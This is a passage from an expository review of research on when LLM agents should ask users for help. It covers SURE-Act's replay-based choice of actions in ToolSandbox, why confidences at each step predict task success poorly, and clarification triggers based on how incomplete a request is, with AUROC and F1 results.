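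The budget is an expected average, so the agent can exceed it. With a lower penalty per request, the calculation predicted 1.1 requests per task, but the agent made 2.2. The extra requests would matter if the mentor were a person with little time. The calculation also treats all failures alike, so it gives the agent no special reason to ask before an irreversible action.

### Trying every option from the same situation

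Liu and colleagues include irreversible errors in the calculation. They worked in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools while talking to a user, and saved 1,036 situations in which an agent had to decide what to do. They made a copy of each situation for every available option, forced the agent to take that option for one turn, and then let it finish the task in its usual way. This gave 3,115 outcomes, each with a score of

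success − interaction cost − critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepts without the required authorization. The weights used here are equal, so one critical error cancels out one success. A designer would probably want a much larger penalty for a mistaken payment.

SURE-Act, a small language model, learned to use the last twelve turns of the conversation to predict the three parts of each option's score. It then chose the option with the highest predicted total. This is policy lookahead applied to each possible next action, because the model predicts the scores as if the agent will return to its usual policy after one turn.

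That assumption fails if SURE-Act keeps intervening. When it could intervene throughout a run, it overrode the agent at 93% of decisions, and the benchmark score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the run once SURE-Act has chosen the same option three times in a row. With this rule, SURE-Act overrode about a fifth of decisions, and the score rose by 0.03. On 89 new task families, agents of three sizes gained between 0.02 and 0.06 on average. For the two sizes with a reported margin of error across task families, the margin was wide enough to include no gain.

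Critical errors became more common in every comparison that reported them separately, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The score rose because the agents completed more of their tasks. Liu and colleagues describe this as a result about competence, not safety.

There is also little evidence that SURE-Act learned to predict consequences. On the new families of tasks, it identified the best option no better than chance. A fixed schedule that always imposed the same option, about as often as SURE-Act imposed one, raised the score by 0.01, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The training data were also unreliable, since the best option changed in 345 of 725 situations when the researchers repeated the replays.

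SURE-Act chose to ask the user at only 0.4% of decisions. Situations in which asking would have been best accounted for 45% of its shortfall relative to a perfect choice of options. But asking once doesn't make the rest of a run safe. Of the replays that began with a forced question, 4.3% included a critical error, because the agent could still take an unauthorized action later.

### Why confidence in each step says little about the task

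An agent's confidence can be correct for every step and still be wrong for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. In one version, both steps succeed on heads, so the task succeeds half the time. In the other, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, so the task never succeeds. The correct confidence for each step is 50% in both versions, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong for either version of the task.

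The chance that every step of a task succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, as in the survival model of Plaut and colleagues. These chances are hard to estimate for late steps because few runs reach them without an error. If the agent can repair its mistakes, it can still complete the task after a failed step.

Multiplying an agent's confidences across steps can also appear to work for the wrong reason. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1 on household tasks. Across three ways of eliciting the model's confidence, the product predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. When random numbers replaced the confidences, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Every extra step makes the product smaller, and failed runs are longer, so the score mostly measured the length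 of the run. An agent deciding whether to ask for help at step 5 can't use that length, because it doesn't yet know how long the run will be.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared many ways of combining uncertainty across the turns of a run, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. How well scores based on token probabilities predicted failure depended heavily on how the turns were combined. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging the score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23, so runs that started with higher confidence failed more often. Of 240 combinations of score, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below the 0.5 expected from guessing, though only 21 were clearly below it.

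More elaborate weighting didn't help. One method weighted each step by its situation, such as how far the conversation had drifted from the original request. It beat an unweighted combination in 7 of 15 pairings of model and task set, but both had an average AUROC of about 0.43. Bouchard and Chauhan don't treat this as a test of SAUP, the method that inspired theirs, because their data lacked the separate records of the agent's reasoning and the labels for each situation that SAUP uses.

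Two other approaches did better. In the first, the model judged its own finished run. In the second, the researchers ran the task three more times and checked whether the agent used the same tools. When the best score of each kind was chosen for every pairing, AUROC averaged 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement between runs. These averages are somewhat optimistic, since nobody would know in advance which score to use.

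Neither figure shows how well a live trigger would work, because the researchers calculated all the scores after the runs ended. An agent can repeat a whole run in a simulator, but it can't make a real payment three more times to check whether it would act the same way. A live agent could instead sample its next action several times. When Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with one model on airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59. Oh and colleagues, also using completed runs, found AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69 for simpler scores from GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5.

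In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that passes the competing answers, along with the support for each, from step to step. They have tested it only on question answering.

Even an agent that knew its exact chance of failure would need to consider how easily a mistake could be undone when deciding when to ask. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. The two runs could be equally likely to fail, but only the first mistake is easy to undo. An agent should intervene where doing so improves the expected outcome most, which applies the condition for worthwhile intervention to a single moment.

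### What the user wants and what an action will do

A low confidence score can mean that a task is difficult or that the request is vague. Asking the user makes sense when the request is vague, but it may not help when the task is difficult. Matsnev therefore had agents report two numbers at each step, one for how incomplete the request was and one for how confident they were in their next action. If the incompleteness score was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent had to ask for clarification.

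To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the requests in two sets of tasks. A shopping request might lose the product's colour, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued.

Matsnev measured the results with F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. Across five models, the average F1 was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. On average, these scores were 0.21 to 0.28 higher than those of two methods that used a single confidence score. But an agent that asked about every request would score 0.67, because half of the requests were incomplete. The agents correctly decided whether to ask 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% of the time on shopping tasks, the latter no better than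 chance.

| Model and tasks | Incomplete requests that led to a question | Questions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, household | 48% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 11% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7, household | 61% | 74% |
| GLM-4.7, shopping | 83% | 69% |

Shopping requests may be harder to judge because a request for a shirt that doesn't mention a colour can look complete, and some buyers don't mind which colour they get. Reporting the extra number also slightly lowered the success rate, which averaged 27.0% across these tasks and three ordinary benchmarks, compared with 28.6% for agents that reported only their confidence. In some of the failed runs, the agent devoted much of its reasoning to whether the request was complete and little to the task itself.

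Uncertainty about the request is a useful trigger for asking because a missing detail is absent from the start. The agent can ask before it has done anything, without predicting where its plan will lead.

An agent often becomes uncertain about consequences later, once it has started the task. It may know which folder the user wants to delete but discover only after opening it that another program might need the files. The user may not know whether it does. The agent could search for the answer, make a copy first or ask whoever maintains the other program. It has to do this before deleting the folder, because the deletion can't be undone.

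To choose between searching and asking, an agent has to work out who or what has the missing information. Liu and colleagues tested SURE-Act on 24 pairs of situations. The same fact was missing from both situations in a pair, but the agent could look it up in one, and only the user knew it in the other. SURE-Act favored searching in both, so it got none of the pairs right.
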